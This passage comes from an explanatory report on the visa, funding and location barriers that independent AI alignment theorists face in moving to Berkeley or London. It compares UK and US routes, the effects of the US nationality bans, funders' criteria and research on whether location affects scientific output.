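- significant technical, commercial or entrepreneurial contributions to a digital company that makes products
- exceptional ability shown through research

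For exceptional promise, an expert must endorse the research, but the rules don't explicitly require publication. This makes forum posts easier to use as evidence than under the O-1 criterion on scholarly articles. A researcher who has written influential posts and maintains a widely used open-source tool might meet both the research and recognition criteria.

Tech Nation asks for three letters, compared with one or two for the academies. Each must come from a recognised expert who has known the applicant's work in detail for at least 12 months. These experts don't have to live in Britain, so a researcher with strong support in Berkeley may find these letters easier to get.

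A person whom Tech Nation endorses for exceptional promise needs five years in the UK before they can settle, compared with three for exceptional talent. A researcher who could pass either Tech Nation's test or an academy's would usually do better with the academy, but somebody who mainly builds software shouldn't present their career as pure research to save two years.

### Visas that need no endorsement or job

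The Youth Mobility visa would probably have let Thibodeau live in London for two years without a job. It lets people from certain countries, normally aged 18 to 30, work in Britain. The upper age limit is 35 for Canadians, Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans. Since early 2024, all of these except South Koreans have also been able to apply for a third year.

Visa holders can be self-employed, but they can't hire anyone, must rent any business premises and can't own more than £5,000 of business equipment. Those limits rarely matter to theorists who need only a laptop. A person can use the scheme only once, so somebody with six months of funding may want to save it for a longer grant.

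The High Potential Individual visa is for people who graduated from a leading university outside the UK in the last five years. It lasts two years, or three for PhD graduates. In November 2025, the government widened the eligible list from roughly the world's top 50 universities to the top 100, with a limit of 8,000 applications a year. Applicants must also speak English and usually show some savings. They don't have to describe their research, so a mathematician with an eligible degree can work on alignment theory even if an academy wouldn't recognise the work.

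Graduates of British universities have a similar option in the Graduate visa, which lets them stay after their degree to work for an employer or for themselves. It might solve the problem of Dragon God, the master's student who wanted a year or two for independent research. The government is cutting the stay from two years to 18 months for most students who apply from January 1, 2027, but PhD graduates will still get three years. A master's student who is eligible in December 2026 gains six months by applying before the new year.

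None of these three visas leads directly to settlement, and time on them doesn't count toward settlement under the Global Talent rules. Still, a theorist could use two years in London to build a research record, find an affiliation and meet someone eminent enough to write a recommendation. People on these visas can generally switch to Global Talent without leaving Britain.

#### Research as a visitor

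Visitors can usually stay in Britain for up to six months. Since January 2024, the rules have let scientists, researchers and academics do research during a visit, which makes a short collaboration easier. Visitors still can't take a job with a UK organisation, freelance for one or live in the country through repeated visits.

The source of the money also matters. British organisations can generally pay a visitor's reasonable expenses but not a salary, apart from narrow exceptions such as some invited lectures. A theorist who spends six weeks in London writing a paper, living on savings or a Canadian grant, is in a fairly safe position. Anyone joining a structured programme with a stipend, including at MATS's London office, should get specific advice first.

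### Government Authorised Exchange

The Government Authorised Exchange (GAE) visa, the closest British equivalent of the American J-1, covers temporary research, training and fellowships. The researcher doesn't need an ordinary job, but a licensed sponsor must take responsibility for the visit. Universities often use it for visiting researchers, so a theorist with a grant could ask a professor about being hosted by the professor's department.

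The government has recently opened part of this route, the Future Technology Research and Innovation scheme, to more technology businesses. Innovate UK's *More businesses to benefit from critical technology scheme* (November 2026) explains the changes. UKRI can endorse a business that works on a critical technology, including AI, for a GAE licence. The business can then host researchers and technical specialists for up to two years.

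To qualify, the business must have received research and innovation funding from an approved type of source. UK-based accelerators, venture capital funds and charitable or philanthropic funders now count. An alignment start-up in London could qualify with such funding from a British charity, but not with a grant from Manifund or another American funder. The business also no longer needs a Skilled Worker licence before it applies.

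The scheme suits researchers whom a company wants to host but can't treat as employees, which was the problem with the Anthropic fellowship. It might also support a fellowship like Mox's in San Francisco, but Innovate UK describes eligible hosts as businesses, so a charity should check whether it can apply. The visits are supposed to be additional to the host's core work, and a company that used them to fill permanent research posts would risk its licence.

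These changes are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether alignment organisations will use them. Until one does, a theorist who wants this visa needs a university or another existing sponsor. They should also check that the sponsor accepts their grant, because it has to confirm the details of the placement.

### Fees, renewal and settlement

The Global Talent application costs £766, of which £561 is for the endorsement and £205 is for the visa. The health surcharge usually adds £1,035 for each year of the visa. The total depends mainly on how long they want to stay:

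| Length of visa | Application fees | Health surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £766 | £1,035 | £1,801 |
| Three years | £766 | £3,105 | £3,871 |
| Five years | £766 | £5,175 | £5,941 |

At the exchange rate used above, a five-year visa would cost about a fifth of the LTFF's average grant, and a one-year visa about 6%. A partner or child pays the same application fee and normally a surcharge too. Somebody with one year of funding could choose a short visa and renew it when the next grant arrives, but would pay application fees again.

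The Global Talent visa has lower fees than the employer-sponsored Skilled Worker visa. According to the British Academy, a five-year Skilled Worker application costs £1,865 before the health surcharge, and the employer may also have to pay a skills charge that doesn't apply to Global Talent.

To renew their visa or qualify for settlement, grantees must have "earned money in the UK" in their endorsed field during their last period of permission. The *Immigration Rules Appendix Global Talent* sets no minimum amount and doesn't specify whether a personal grant counts as earnings.

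A theorist who lives in London on a grant from a British funder can reasonably argue that they have earned money in the UK from their research. The argument may be weaker for someone living on savings or an American grant that pays for no particular services. A small consulting contract with a UK organisation, or a paid lecture on alignment, would be clearer evidence. Researchers should keep contracts, invoices and tax records from the start, even if they don't plan to apply for an extension for years.

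People with an endorsement from UKRI or one of the three academies can apply to settle after three years. They must pass an English test and the Life in the UK test, and normally can't spend more than 180 days abroad in any 12 months. Absences for research related to their endorsement don't count against that limit. A theorist could therefore live in London and make long research visits to Berkeley, if they had the right US status and kept proof of what they did there.

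In November 2025, the Home Office proposed a standard ten-year wait for settlement in Britain but planned to keep a three-year wait for Global Talent holders. The shorter waits still applied in September 2026, when Lewis Silkin's *Global Talent Expansion* (2026) gave the time to settlement as three or five years.

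## Who is shut out by nationality, credentials or cost?

Two researchers with the same grant and the same papers can have very different options because of their nationality. A Canadian can visit Berkeley without a visa. As of December 2026, an Iranian normally can't get a US visa of any kind, even one who meets the O-1 criteria. Some researchers whose nationality doesn't exclude them are still shut out because they lack the credentials or the money.

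### The US entry ban

President Trump's current ban took effect on January 1, 2026. The State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026), last updated on February 2, lists 39 countries.

| Visas the ban covers | Countries |
|---|---|
| Almost all visas | Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Burma, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Laos, Libya, Mali, Niger, Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Yemen |
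| Visitor, student, exchange and immigrant visas | Angola, Antigua and Barbuda, Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Dominica, Gabon, The Gambia, Malawi, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo, Tonga, Venezuela, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Immigrant visas only | Turkmenistan |

The full ban also applies to anyone travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. In early December, Owusu-Mensah's *Full List* (2026) still showed the same 19 countries under the full ban.

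The partial ban closes the least demanding visa routes to independent researchers and leaves open the ones that need a petitioner. A Nigerian theorist can't come to Berkeley for two months on a B-1, or get the J-1 that both MATS and Mox use for foreign participants. The H-1B and O-1 remain open, though the O-1 also requires national or international acclaim, and consular officers must shorten the validity of both visas where the law allows. The ban also removes the usual way to build an O-1 case, which is to spend a year in the Bay Area first.

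Dual nationals can avoid the ban by applying with the passport of a country that isn't on the list, so an Iranian who has become a Canadian citizen can travel as a Canadian. The green-card queue, however, depends on country of birth. The ban also doesn't apply to people who were in the United States or held a valid visa on the day it began. Officials can make exceptions in the national interest case by case, but researchers have no general exemption like the one for athletes travelling to the World Cup.

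The proclamation, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that these governments keep poor records or share too little information for US officials to vet their citizens. It also cites the share of visitors who overstay. For Malawi, that was 22.45% of business and tourist visitors and 31.99% of students and exchange visitors. For Nigeria, the figures were 5.56% and 11.90%. Antigua and Dominica are on the list because they have sold citizenship to people who don't live there. These are better reasons to check applicants from some countries more carefully than to refuse a mathematician whose degrees and employment history are easy to verify in a third country.

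For a time, the government also stopped deciding requests for work permits and green cards from nationals of the 39 countries who already lived in the United States, as Reuters reported in *US judge strikes down Trump policies targeting immigrants from 39 countries* (2026). A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the freeze was illegal, according to ABC News' *Judge says Trump admin illegally paused immigration benefits due to 'anti-immigrant animus'* (2026). The ruling helps people already in the country, but it doesn't lift the entry ban.

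### The pause on immigrant visas

A separate policy affected people applying for green cards from abroad. On January 21, 2026, the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries, including Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Pakistan and Russia. It argued that immigrants from these countries were likely to rely on public benefits.

Judge Jeannette Vargas in New York struck down the pause on August 21 because US law forbids discrimination by nationality in issuing immigrant visas. Five of the plaintiffs had filed employment-based petitions for themselves, according to NPR's *Trump administration's 75-country visa ban was illegal, judge rules* (2026). A theorist who self-petitioned from São Paulo would have been in the same position.

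The State Department's *Immigrant Visa Processing Updates for Nationalities at High Risk* (2026) confirms that the pause is no longer in effect. The pause covered 75 countries, but 23 of them are also under the entry ban, so the ruling reopened the route for citizens of only 52.

Even for them, it has reopened slowly. The State Department has appealed, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down State Department’s 75-Country Immigrant Visa Ban* (2026) notes. By late October, an appeals court had kept the pause struck down but temporarily suspended part of the order on earlier refusals. About 43,000 applications have a refusal note on file from the pause, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (2026).

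USCIS found that Fernando Lizcano, a self-petitioning medical researcher in Bogotá, qualified for an EB-1A, but he was still waiting for the visa in October, according to KJZZ's *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* (2026). The State Department had stopped processing visas while it trained consular staff to identify immigrants who might need public support. Such checks could be hard on independent researchers, since somebody with a one-year grant and no job offer will probably find it harder to prove that they can support themselves than somebody with a salary.

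### Visa bonds

Citizens of 50 countries must post a bond to get a US business or tourist visa. The consular officer sets the amount at $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 during the interview, according to the State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026), updated on October 2. The government returns the money if the visitor keeps to the terms and leaves on time.

All 19 countries under the partial ban are on this list. Their citizens already can't get visitor visas, so the bond mainly affects people from the other 31 countries, which include Algeria, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Georgia, Nepal and Uganda. A $15,000 bond would tie up about 40% of a Ugandan theorist's grant during the visit if the grant were $37,000, the LTFF's old average.

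The bond doesn't apply to J, H or O visas, according to Boston University's *B-1 Visa Bond Pilot Program Expanded*, so a Ugandan who could get either a B-1 or a J-1 might prefer the J-1. The State Department also lets a third party post the bond and refunds whoever paid. A funder could put up $15,000 for a three-month visit and get it all back unless the visitor broke the terms, which would cost the funder much less than a grant of the same size.

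The department considers the bonds a success. *US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries* (Lee, 2026) reports that nearly 45,500 visitors from the 50 countries overstayed in 2024, against fewer than 50 in the first ten months of the pilot. Those numbers aren't really comparable, because the department added most of the countries only in January 2026 or later, and far fewer people travelled. Visitor visas for the listed countries fell by 83%. Nearly half of the roughly 20,000 applicants who needed a bond chose not to pay. Some presumably planned to overstay and others didn't have the money, but the figures don't separate the two groups. The entry ban must also account for part of the 83% fall, since it stopped visitor visas for 19 of the 50 countries.

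### The same grant with six passports

The table combines these rules for researchers who hold one passport, live in the country that issued it, and meet the other conditions of each route.

| Citizen of | Short visit | J-1 | O-1 or H-1B | Green card from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No visa needed | Open | Open | Open, with a queue for the waiver |
| India | Visa | Open | Open | Open, with very long queues |
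| Brazil | Visa | Open | Open | Open again since August, with delays |
| Uganda | Visa and bond | Open | Open | Open again since August, with delays |
| Nigeria | Closed | Closed | Open, often with a shorter visa | Closed |
| Iran | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Even when a visa route is open, applicants can face a long wait because they depend on their local consulate. In September the State Department told all its posts to resume immigrant visas, but only a handful had done so two weeks later, according to a lawyer quoted by Kumar in *'No visa issued, no interview': US attorney flags green card lottery delays* (2026). Applicants may not be able to use a faster post elsewhere, because the department now handles both temporary and immigrant applicants in their country of residence, according to notices listed in its *U.S. Visas News*. The notices also announce that it has reorganised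 visa services in Africa around regional hubs. A researcher who lives far from a hub may need a flight, and perhaps another country's visa, to attend the interview.

Britain restricts applicants by nationality less than the United States does on the visas most relevant to researchers without a sponsor. Its Youth Mobility visa is open only to certain nationalities, but the Global Talent visa depends on an endorsement and the High Potential Individual visa on a degree. An Iranian theorist with a strong research record therefore has a much better chance of moving to London than to Berkeley.

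### What funders and officers count as promise

A theorist whose nationality makes visas easier to get still needs a record that looks impressive. Alignment funders and immigration officers often disagree about what counts as impressive. Two of the LTFF's older payout reports allow a comparison, because the fund's managers explained individual grants in detail.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report, Adam Gleave explained why he supported giving $60,000 to Adam Shimi, who wanted to spend a year on alignment after a PhD in distributed computing. Gleave particularly liked a literature review that Shimi had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. He also valued that Evan Hubinger, an experienced alignment researcher, was mentoring Shimi for an hour a week. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations.

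An immigration officer would probably have ranked this evidence in the opposite order. Shimi had published at peer-reviewed conferences, including a leading one in distributed computing, so he could have met the O-1 criterion on scholarly articles with the work that impressed Gleave less. He would have had to explain the forum review at length, and the mentoring would not have counted.

The same report lists a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth to test whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Four of the six fund managers gave his application the maximum score, and the report praised his influence on leading safety researchers. The other two examples come from *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). Joe Collman received $35,000 to continue his work on methods for supervising AI systems, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Andrei Alexandru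 received $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning.

| Researcher | What persuaded the fund | What could persuade an O-1 officer |
|---|---|---|
| Shimi | A forum literature review, research experience, a mentor | Conference papers, though few people had cited them |
| Wentworth | Influence on other researchers | Detailed expert letters, with published work that builds on his |
| Collman | A new problem he had found with debate, and an interview | Very little, unless other researchers had published on the problem |
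| Alexandru | Interest in AI safety and room to learn | Almost nothing yet |

Gleave acknowledged that Collman had produced limited tangible output after several rounds of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, but planned to put more weight on concrete results next time. Hubinger wrote that Alexandru wasn't yet very knowledgeable or experienced. He recommended the grant partly because he saw no strongly negative signs, an argument that would fail in an O-1 petition.

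The officers' stricter standard is easy to defend. A funder can back many people with small grants and accept that some projects will fail. The May report includes $3,273 for David Reber to work on a theoretical model of cautious AI agents, and by July he had stopped working with the researcher who proposed it. The O-1, by contrast, is for people who have already reached the top of their field, so a promising plan isn't enough. Officers also have good reason to want evidence from people with no connection to the applicant, because alignment is a small field in which funders and applicants know each other. Hubinger, for example, stayed out of the fund's decision on Shimi because they worked together.

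The officers also look for different things than the funders do. Wentworth got the fund's top scores without going to graduate school, while a conventional academic with dozens of cited papers on another subject might satisfy an officer but have little to offer alignment theory. The two standards are closer on visa routes that consider future work. Shimi's PhD would have met the degree requirement for both the national interest waiver and Britain's Global Talent visa, and his research plan would have been part of either application.

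Nationality can also make it harder to obtain the credentials. The fund gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD in Britain, where he had offers from Oxford, Cambridge, UCL and Imperial. Gleave explained that after Brexit, little PhD funding was available to people who weren't UK citizens, and that Elders was ineligible for most of it. Without a private funder, someone in his position might have been unable to do a doctorate, whatever their ability, and would then have looked weaker in later visa applications.

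### A six-month grant and a two-year grant

Two hypothetical theorists each live on $5,000 a month. One has a six-month grant of $30,000, and the other has two years of funding worth $120,000. Both live outside the United States and Britain and come from countries with no ban or bond.

The table uses the prices and processing times from earlier sections, with currencies converted at $1.33 to the pound. The O-1 figure is a rough total based on the few public examples, and the green-card figures leave out legal and consular fees.

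| Route | Time before the move | Known cost | Share of six-month grant | Share of two-year grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 through Mox | One to two weeks at Mox, then the consulate | $4,680 for six months, $9,360 for a year | 16% | 8% |
| O-1A, premium processing | Three weeks or more, then the consulate | About $10,000 | 33% | 8% |
| EB-1A, premium processing | Three weeks or more, then up to two years at the consulate | $3,980 | 13% | 3% |
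| National interest waiver, premium processing | Perhaps three years in the queue, then the consulate | $3,980 | 13% | 3% |
| UK Global Talent, peer review | About eight weeks | $2,395 for one year, $3,772 for two | 8% | 3% |

For the six-month grantee, a short visit is the only US option that clearly makes sense. An O-1 would cost a third of the grant, and the processing time in the table doesn't include preparing the petition. Both green-card routes could easily take longer than the grant lasts. If the theorist applied for the Global Talent visa on the first day of the grant, about four months of it would be left when the visa arrived.

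The theorist with two years of funding has time to wait for a visa. If the grant began in January 2027, a Global Talent visa could arrive in March, and the theorist would have about 22 months in London. An O-1 with premium processing might take a similar time. An employer that entered the theorist in the H-1B lottery in March could bring them over in October, with 15 months of funding left. A national interest waiver would probably still arrive too late.

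A longer grant also supports a longer O-1 work plan and, if the funder is on UKRI's list, could open Britain's endorsed-funder route. But a longer grant doesn't solve the problem of the H-1B wage. Both theorists live on $60,000 a year, too little to pay for the $110,000 job in the earlier fiscal-sponsorship example.

Funders could reduce some of these differences at little cost. They could let a six-month grant start when the visa arrives instead of on a fixed date, or pay the visa costs separately. They could also commit two years of funding to a person, with a review after the first year. None of this would help people whose nationality makes them ineligible for the visa.

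### What the public records can show

No public dataset seems to count alignment grantees by nationality. The LTFF's report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists names, amounts and purposes, so it shows where a grantee lives only when the purpose mentions it, as with Iván Godoy's group in Buenos Aires. The records are also incomplete, since the May 2021 report includes two anonymous grants, and by July the fund had made public reports optional for grantees. Guessing nationality from surnames would be unreliable.

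MATS would be a better source because it selects from a large international pool and helps with visas. In its announcement for autumn 2026, it reports having 527 alumni and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't break its alumni down by nationality (MATS, 2026).

Even a complete breakdown by country would be hard to interpret. It might include few Nigerians because few applied, because MATS accepted few of them, or because consulates refused those who were accepted. If it included many, some might never have entered the United States, since MATS lets exceptional candidates take part remotely. To measure the effect of visas, MATS would need to publish how many people from each country applied, received an offer, asked for a visa and got one.

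Any count of refusals understates how many people are shut out, because some never apply. A mathematician in Tehran who reads about the entry ban may decide not to learn about alignment at all, and so leave no rejected application, refused visa or forum post. Nobody knows how many people this leaves out.

Forum posts show that the problem exists and how it works, but they can't show how common it is. Only a handful of people have described it in public, mostly in English on sites that alignment researchers already use. One of the clearest accounts is by Jacques Thibodeau, whose Canadian passport gives him more options than most. People whose passports give them fewer options probably have worse problems, but they are also less likely to take part in these discussions.

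### Are funding and mentoring tighter limits?

A sceptic could argue that visa rules exclude few people who were likely to change the field, because the strongest researchers eventually get an O-1, a university post or a job at a company. On this view, money and experienced supervisors are scarcer than visas.

There is good evidence for the second half of that argument. The LTFF used to turn down most applications and has since closed. Someone who can't get a grant doesn't get as far as working out how to move with one. Gleave wrote in 2021 that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because people struggle to be productive in isolation. He also described mentorship as a major bottleneck in AI safety, though he thought it might soon ease. A visa doesn't provide a mentor, and moving to Berkeley may not make a weak theorist any better.

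The claim that the strongest candidates get in is less convincing. It depends on officers and alignment researchers picking the same people, and the LTFF's reports suggest that they often wouldn't. The entry ban also applies regardless of ability. An Iranian who proved a famous theorem would meet the EB-1A criteria but still need an individual exception to get the visa. MATS describes AI safety as "talent-constrained" and looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook. If MATS is right about the shortage, losing even a few good candidates harms the field.

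Which limit is tighter therefore depends largely on the researcher's passport. A Canadian or Australian theorist who can't move probably needs a longer grant or a willing mentor more than a change in the law. For a Nigerian, money could pay for an O-1 petition but can't restore access to the J-1 or the visitor visa. An Iranian with no second passport would have to work outside the United States even with ten years of funding and an offer of supervision in Berkeley.

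## Where do excluded researchers work, and does location affect their research?

Nobody seems to have counted where alignment theorists go when they can't settle in Berkeley or London. In the public examples, some stay at home and collaborate online, and a few have tried cheaper cities with easier entry rules, such as Belgrade. It is harder to tell whether their research suffers, because the best studies of location and scientific output cover other fields, and their findings differ on how much a scientist loses by living in a rich country outside the United States.

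### Staying put and working online

Jacques Thibodeau was content working from Montreal. Dragon God, the master's student in Britain, hoped to move to London, but a PhD at the same university meant staying in another city for several more years. A person can get the Graduate visa only once, so the student had wanted to save it for after the PhD. Visa rules therefore affected both where the student lived and what kind of research the student could do.

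Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, is a good example of remote theory research. Its leader received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and paid four fellows $25 an hour, according to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The fellows talked on a Discord server, met weekly as a group and organized their own sessions to read papers and textbooks together. The first $24,000 or so paid for about 1,000 hours of work. The fellows wrote four explanatory posts and two with small original results, but no papers.

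The leader didn't blame distance for this. Three months is barely enough to learn the subject, and each fellow chose a separate project, which reduced collaboration. An office might have helped, but there was no in-person group to compare the fellows with.

Dovetail (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship of purely mathematical work at £30 an hour. The group had no office and fellows could work from home, but they had to live in the UK and have the right to work there because the money came from ARIA, the British research agency. A theorist in Montreal could have done the same work remotely, but the funding rules excluded them.

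Researchers can also combine remote work with visits. Within the visitor rules, a Canadian theorist could spend two months in Berkeley and one in London each year and work from home the rest of the time, but a Nigerian theorist currently can't make the Berkeley visit.

### The Belgrade office

In 2023, Dušan Nešić and other volunteers opened AI Safety Hub Serbia, an office in Belgrade for AI safety researchers who have trouble getting visas elsewhere. One donor funded the first three months. The office had three rooms, could fit 8 to 15 people, and cost about €550 a month. The project is now called Belgrade AI Safety (BAIS).

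Serbia's main attraction was its entry rules. Citizens of many Western countries could stay for 90 days in any 180. Russian and Chinese citizens could stay for up to 30 days at a time, with no limit on how often they returned. In the comments on the AI Safety Hub Serbia opening announcement, Nešić wrote that they could stay indefinitely by taking a bus to Bosnia once a month. He said he knew people who had done this for about seven years.

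One reader asked what "visa-free work privileges" meant in the announcement, since Serbia's published visa policy covered only the length of stay. Nešić replied that people could work from Serbia without a residence permit, but he didn't cite a rule allowing this. Anyone planning to live there on a grant should check whether it is allowed and whether the 30-day rule still applies.

A monthly border trip took about three hours and cost about €25, according to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*. A residence permit was also fairly cheap, at about €500 to start and €300 a month in tax, or roughly €4,100 for the first year, including health and social insurance.

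Some early guests came because they had to spend time outside the EU before they could return, or were waiting for a US visa. Nešić hoped to have about five people in the office at any time. A few months after the opening, it had one full-time user and one new researcher, and he called the lack of other sign-ups "underwhelming". The rent is €550 a month, which would be €110 per person with five regular users.

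A few guests did well afterwards. One was being hired by Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and another went on to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into the field. It isn't clear how much the office contributed to either. Nešić also found, unexpectedly, that Serbian academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had a physical office.

The office was always short of money. When the rent money ran out in mid-2024, Nešić paid the difference himself. The EA Infrastructure Fund had supported his wider community work in Serbia but not the office. Austin Chen gave another $1,100 but worried that small donations would keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable. Nešić then tried to raise enough for a part-time manager.

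The project had raised about $10,500 by June 2025, according to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, which lists projects seeking donations. That would cover about a year and a half of rent but not much of a salary. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory of local and online groups, still listed BAIS as active in May 2026. So the office seems to have stayed open, though the listing doesn't show how many people use it.

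The low use is weak evidence that few researchers need such a place, because BAIS had no full-time staff and did little promotion, and Belgrade had only a few other people in the field to attract visitors. Belgrade also suits some excluded researchers much better than others. Russia and China aren't on the US entry-ban list, while an Iranian or Nigerian theorist might need a Serbian visa first. When the office opened, its organisers offered to see how they could help with visas, but a few months earlier they had no legal entity that could issue invitations.

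### Israel, Prague and Toronto

Visas don't explain where most of the field's other bases are. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the best-known alignment theorists outside the hubs, leads a research team called CORAL and works in Israel. She is trying to build a mathematical theory of general AI and how to align it. MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy* profile describes her as a PhD student at the Technion, an Israeli university, whose doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL. She also has funders, and nothing in the profile suggests she is in Israel because she couldn't move.

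ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit that mostly works on AI policy, pays her salary. It reports that AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy are funding her work until about the end of 2027. Lightspeed Grants earlier gave $316,900 for this line of research, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* page. She has far more financial security than most independent theorists in Berkeley. AISI and ARIA are British public funders, so British public money can support theoretical research outside Britain, even though Dovetail's fellowship required UK residence.

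Prague became a base for different reasons. The organisers of a 2022 season of events there wanted to bring many people from the effective altruism and rationality communities together. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season* also praised the city and mentioned that Einstein and Kepler had worked there, but did not cite visas as a reason to choose it. Prague is in the EU, so a Russian researcher would face the restrictions there that Belgrade helped them avoid.

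Prague also shows how fragile these bases can be. Its co-working space was already looking for long-term funding when Fixed Point published *Announcing the Prague community space*, and Nešić reports that it had closed by mid-2024. But the local research community didn't depend entirely on it. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* lists a speaker from ACS Research, a group at Charles University in Prague.

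In Canada, the directory lists Trajectory Labs, a co-working and events space in Toronto. Toronto is large enough that it would probably have a group like this even if any Canadian could move to Berkeley.

The directory also lists Monoid, a space in Moscow for mathematics and AI safety, and CEEALAR, which houses about 10 to 20 people at a time in Britain for free, though guests still need permission to enter the UK. CEEALAR was one of the models for the Belgrade office.

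### The case that theory travels well

Alignment theory needs little equipment, whereas an experimental biologist who leaves a laboratory loses access to its equipment. Much alignment theory also appears on public forums, so someone in Belgrade can read a new post as soon as someone in Berkeley can.

Kosoy's career supports this view. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report described her as the author of dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum. This online work had given her a strong reputation among people who could judge it. Oliver Habryka, who handled the application, hadn't fully understood her research agenda but was more excited about her $100,000 grant than about any other in the round.

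Habryka couldn't assess the agenda himself, so he relied mainly on references, several of them from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A newcomer with equally good ideas but no such contacts would have been harder to fund.

Remote jobs could also bring in people who are unwilling to move. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang* argues that moving can destroy nearly all of a person's friendships and contacts, so the field has probably missed some talented people. A commenter agreed, but added that most people find it much harder to work alone than in a team. Funding isolated individuals therefore can't fully replace remote jobs.

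Remote jobs are scarce for beginners. According to a reply in *How important is it to immigrate to USA*, some organisations work remotely, but most of them want experienced people with rare skills. The researchers who need the least mentoring can therefore get remote work most easily.

### What people get from being there

In-person programmes provide several things that a theorist at home has to arrange separately. Pivotal (2026) brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks. Each meets weekly with a mentor, gets weekly support from a research manager, and works near people with related projects. Strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and office space. The meetings could happen by video, but conversations with the other fellows would be difficult to recreate remotely.

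Mox, the San Francisco co-working space, reported 183 members and 377 events in a year. Fifty to eighty people were there on a typical working day. At one event, researchers from an Anthropic programme presented a paper on misalignment before its public release. Forum readers get finished posts at the same time as everyone else, but they may miss early drafts such as this one.

The effect on careers may be larger. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its author and Habryka had each worked at four organisations in the effective altruism and rationality communities, which both credited to the concentration of people in the Bay Area. Habryka also thought he would probably not have started the new version of LessWrong if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially.

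These stories come from people for whom the Bay Area worked out. Someone who moved there, met nobody useful and went home after a year is less likely to write about it, and nobody knows which chance meetings Habryka would have had in another city. A fair test would compare researchers who stayed with similar researchers who had to leave for reasons unrelated to their ability.

### Scientists who had to leave the United States

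The J-1 home-residence rule requires many foreign students on Fulbright fellowships to leave the US after their degree. In *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2008) followed 223 foreign Fulbright fellows who got science PhDs from US universities in the 1990s and early 2000s. They matched each fellow with a foreign student who was not subject to the rule and had graduated from the same department at about the same time, with the same adviser where possible.

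| | Fulbright fellows | Matched group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 223 | 223 |
| Person-years observed | 2,053 | 2,116 |
| Share of those years outside the US | 77.9% | 33.3% |
| People found to have spent time abroad after the PhD | 87.9% | 41.3% |

Kahn and MacGarvie used the visa rule to estimate the effect of location, a method called instrumental variables. Simply comparing people who left with people who stayed would be misleading, because the best researchers may get the most American job offers. The Fulbright fellows spent 44.6 percentage points more of their time abroad than the matched group. If they had published, hypothetically, 0.2 fewer papers a year, the estimated effect of living abroad full-time would be 0.2 divided by 0.446, or about 0.45 fewer papers a year. The real analysis was more complicated and also adjusted for what each person had published before graduating.

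The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have been equally productive. Committees in the home countries choose Fulbright fellows by their own criteria, so the groups could differ in ways that earlier publications don't capture. Even so, the method gives much better evidence than comparing people who chose where to live.

Kahn and MacGarvie found a large loss of output for scientists in poorer countries and no overall loss for those in richer ones, both in an earlier version of their paper and in the final one (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016). This suggests that a scientist who has to live in one of the richest countries can expect to be as productive there as in the United States.

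The 2008 draft found two exceptions. Even in the richest countries, scientists abroad collaborated less with Americans and were less often last author, a position that in many sciences goes to the head of the laboratory. The loss of publications was also largest for people whose backgrounds made them most likely to stay in the United States. If the same is true of alignment, an average would understate the harm to excluded researchers, since they wanted to move.

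### Mathematicians who did and did not move

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, so its scores measure talent before their careers begin. Economists used these scores to compare equally talented participants, and found that those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries and received 56% fewer citations. Two of the economists described the findings in an article for the IMF (2021).

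Those figures describe where people were born, which affects their schooling, income and chance of a research job as well as their access to visas. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) looked at migration more directly by surveying IMO medallists and compiling their life histories. They found that medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times more productive than those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their talent as teenagers.

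"Up to six" means that six is the top of a range. Olympiad scores also don't measure every difference between 18-year-olds who get into Princeton and those who don't, such as ambition, good English or a helpful teacher. American universities try to select for some of these qualities, so part of the gap is probably due to who they admitted.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that 66% of participants from developing countries wanted to study in the United States, but only 25% did. They estimated that using scholarships to remove financial barriers to study could raise the scientific output of future groups of talented students by 42%. This is not an estimate of the gain from easier work visas.

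The two research teams disagree most about rich countries. Kahn and MacGarvie found no general loss of output there, while the olympiad study found a big advantage for people who chose the United States over other destinations. Kahn and MacGarvie's result deserves more weight here because a visa rule did much to determine who left the United States. But everyone in their study had already spent years at an American university. The olympiad study includes the effect of getting that training, which may explain some of the advantage it found.

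### How far this applies to alignment theory

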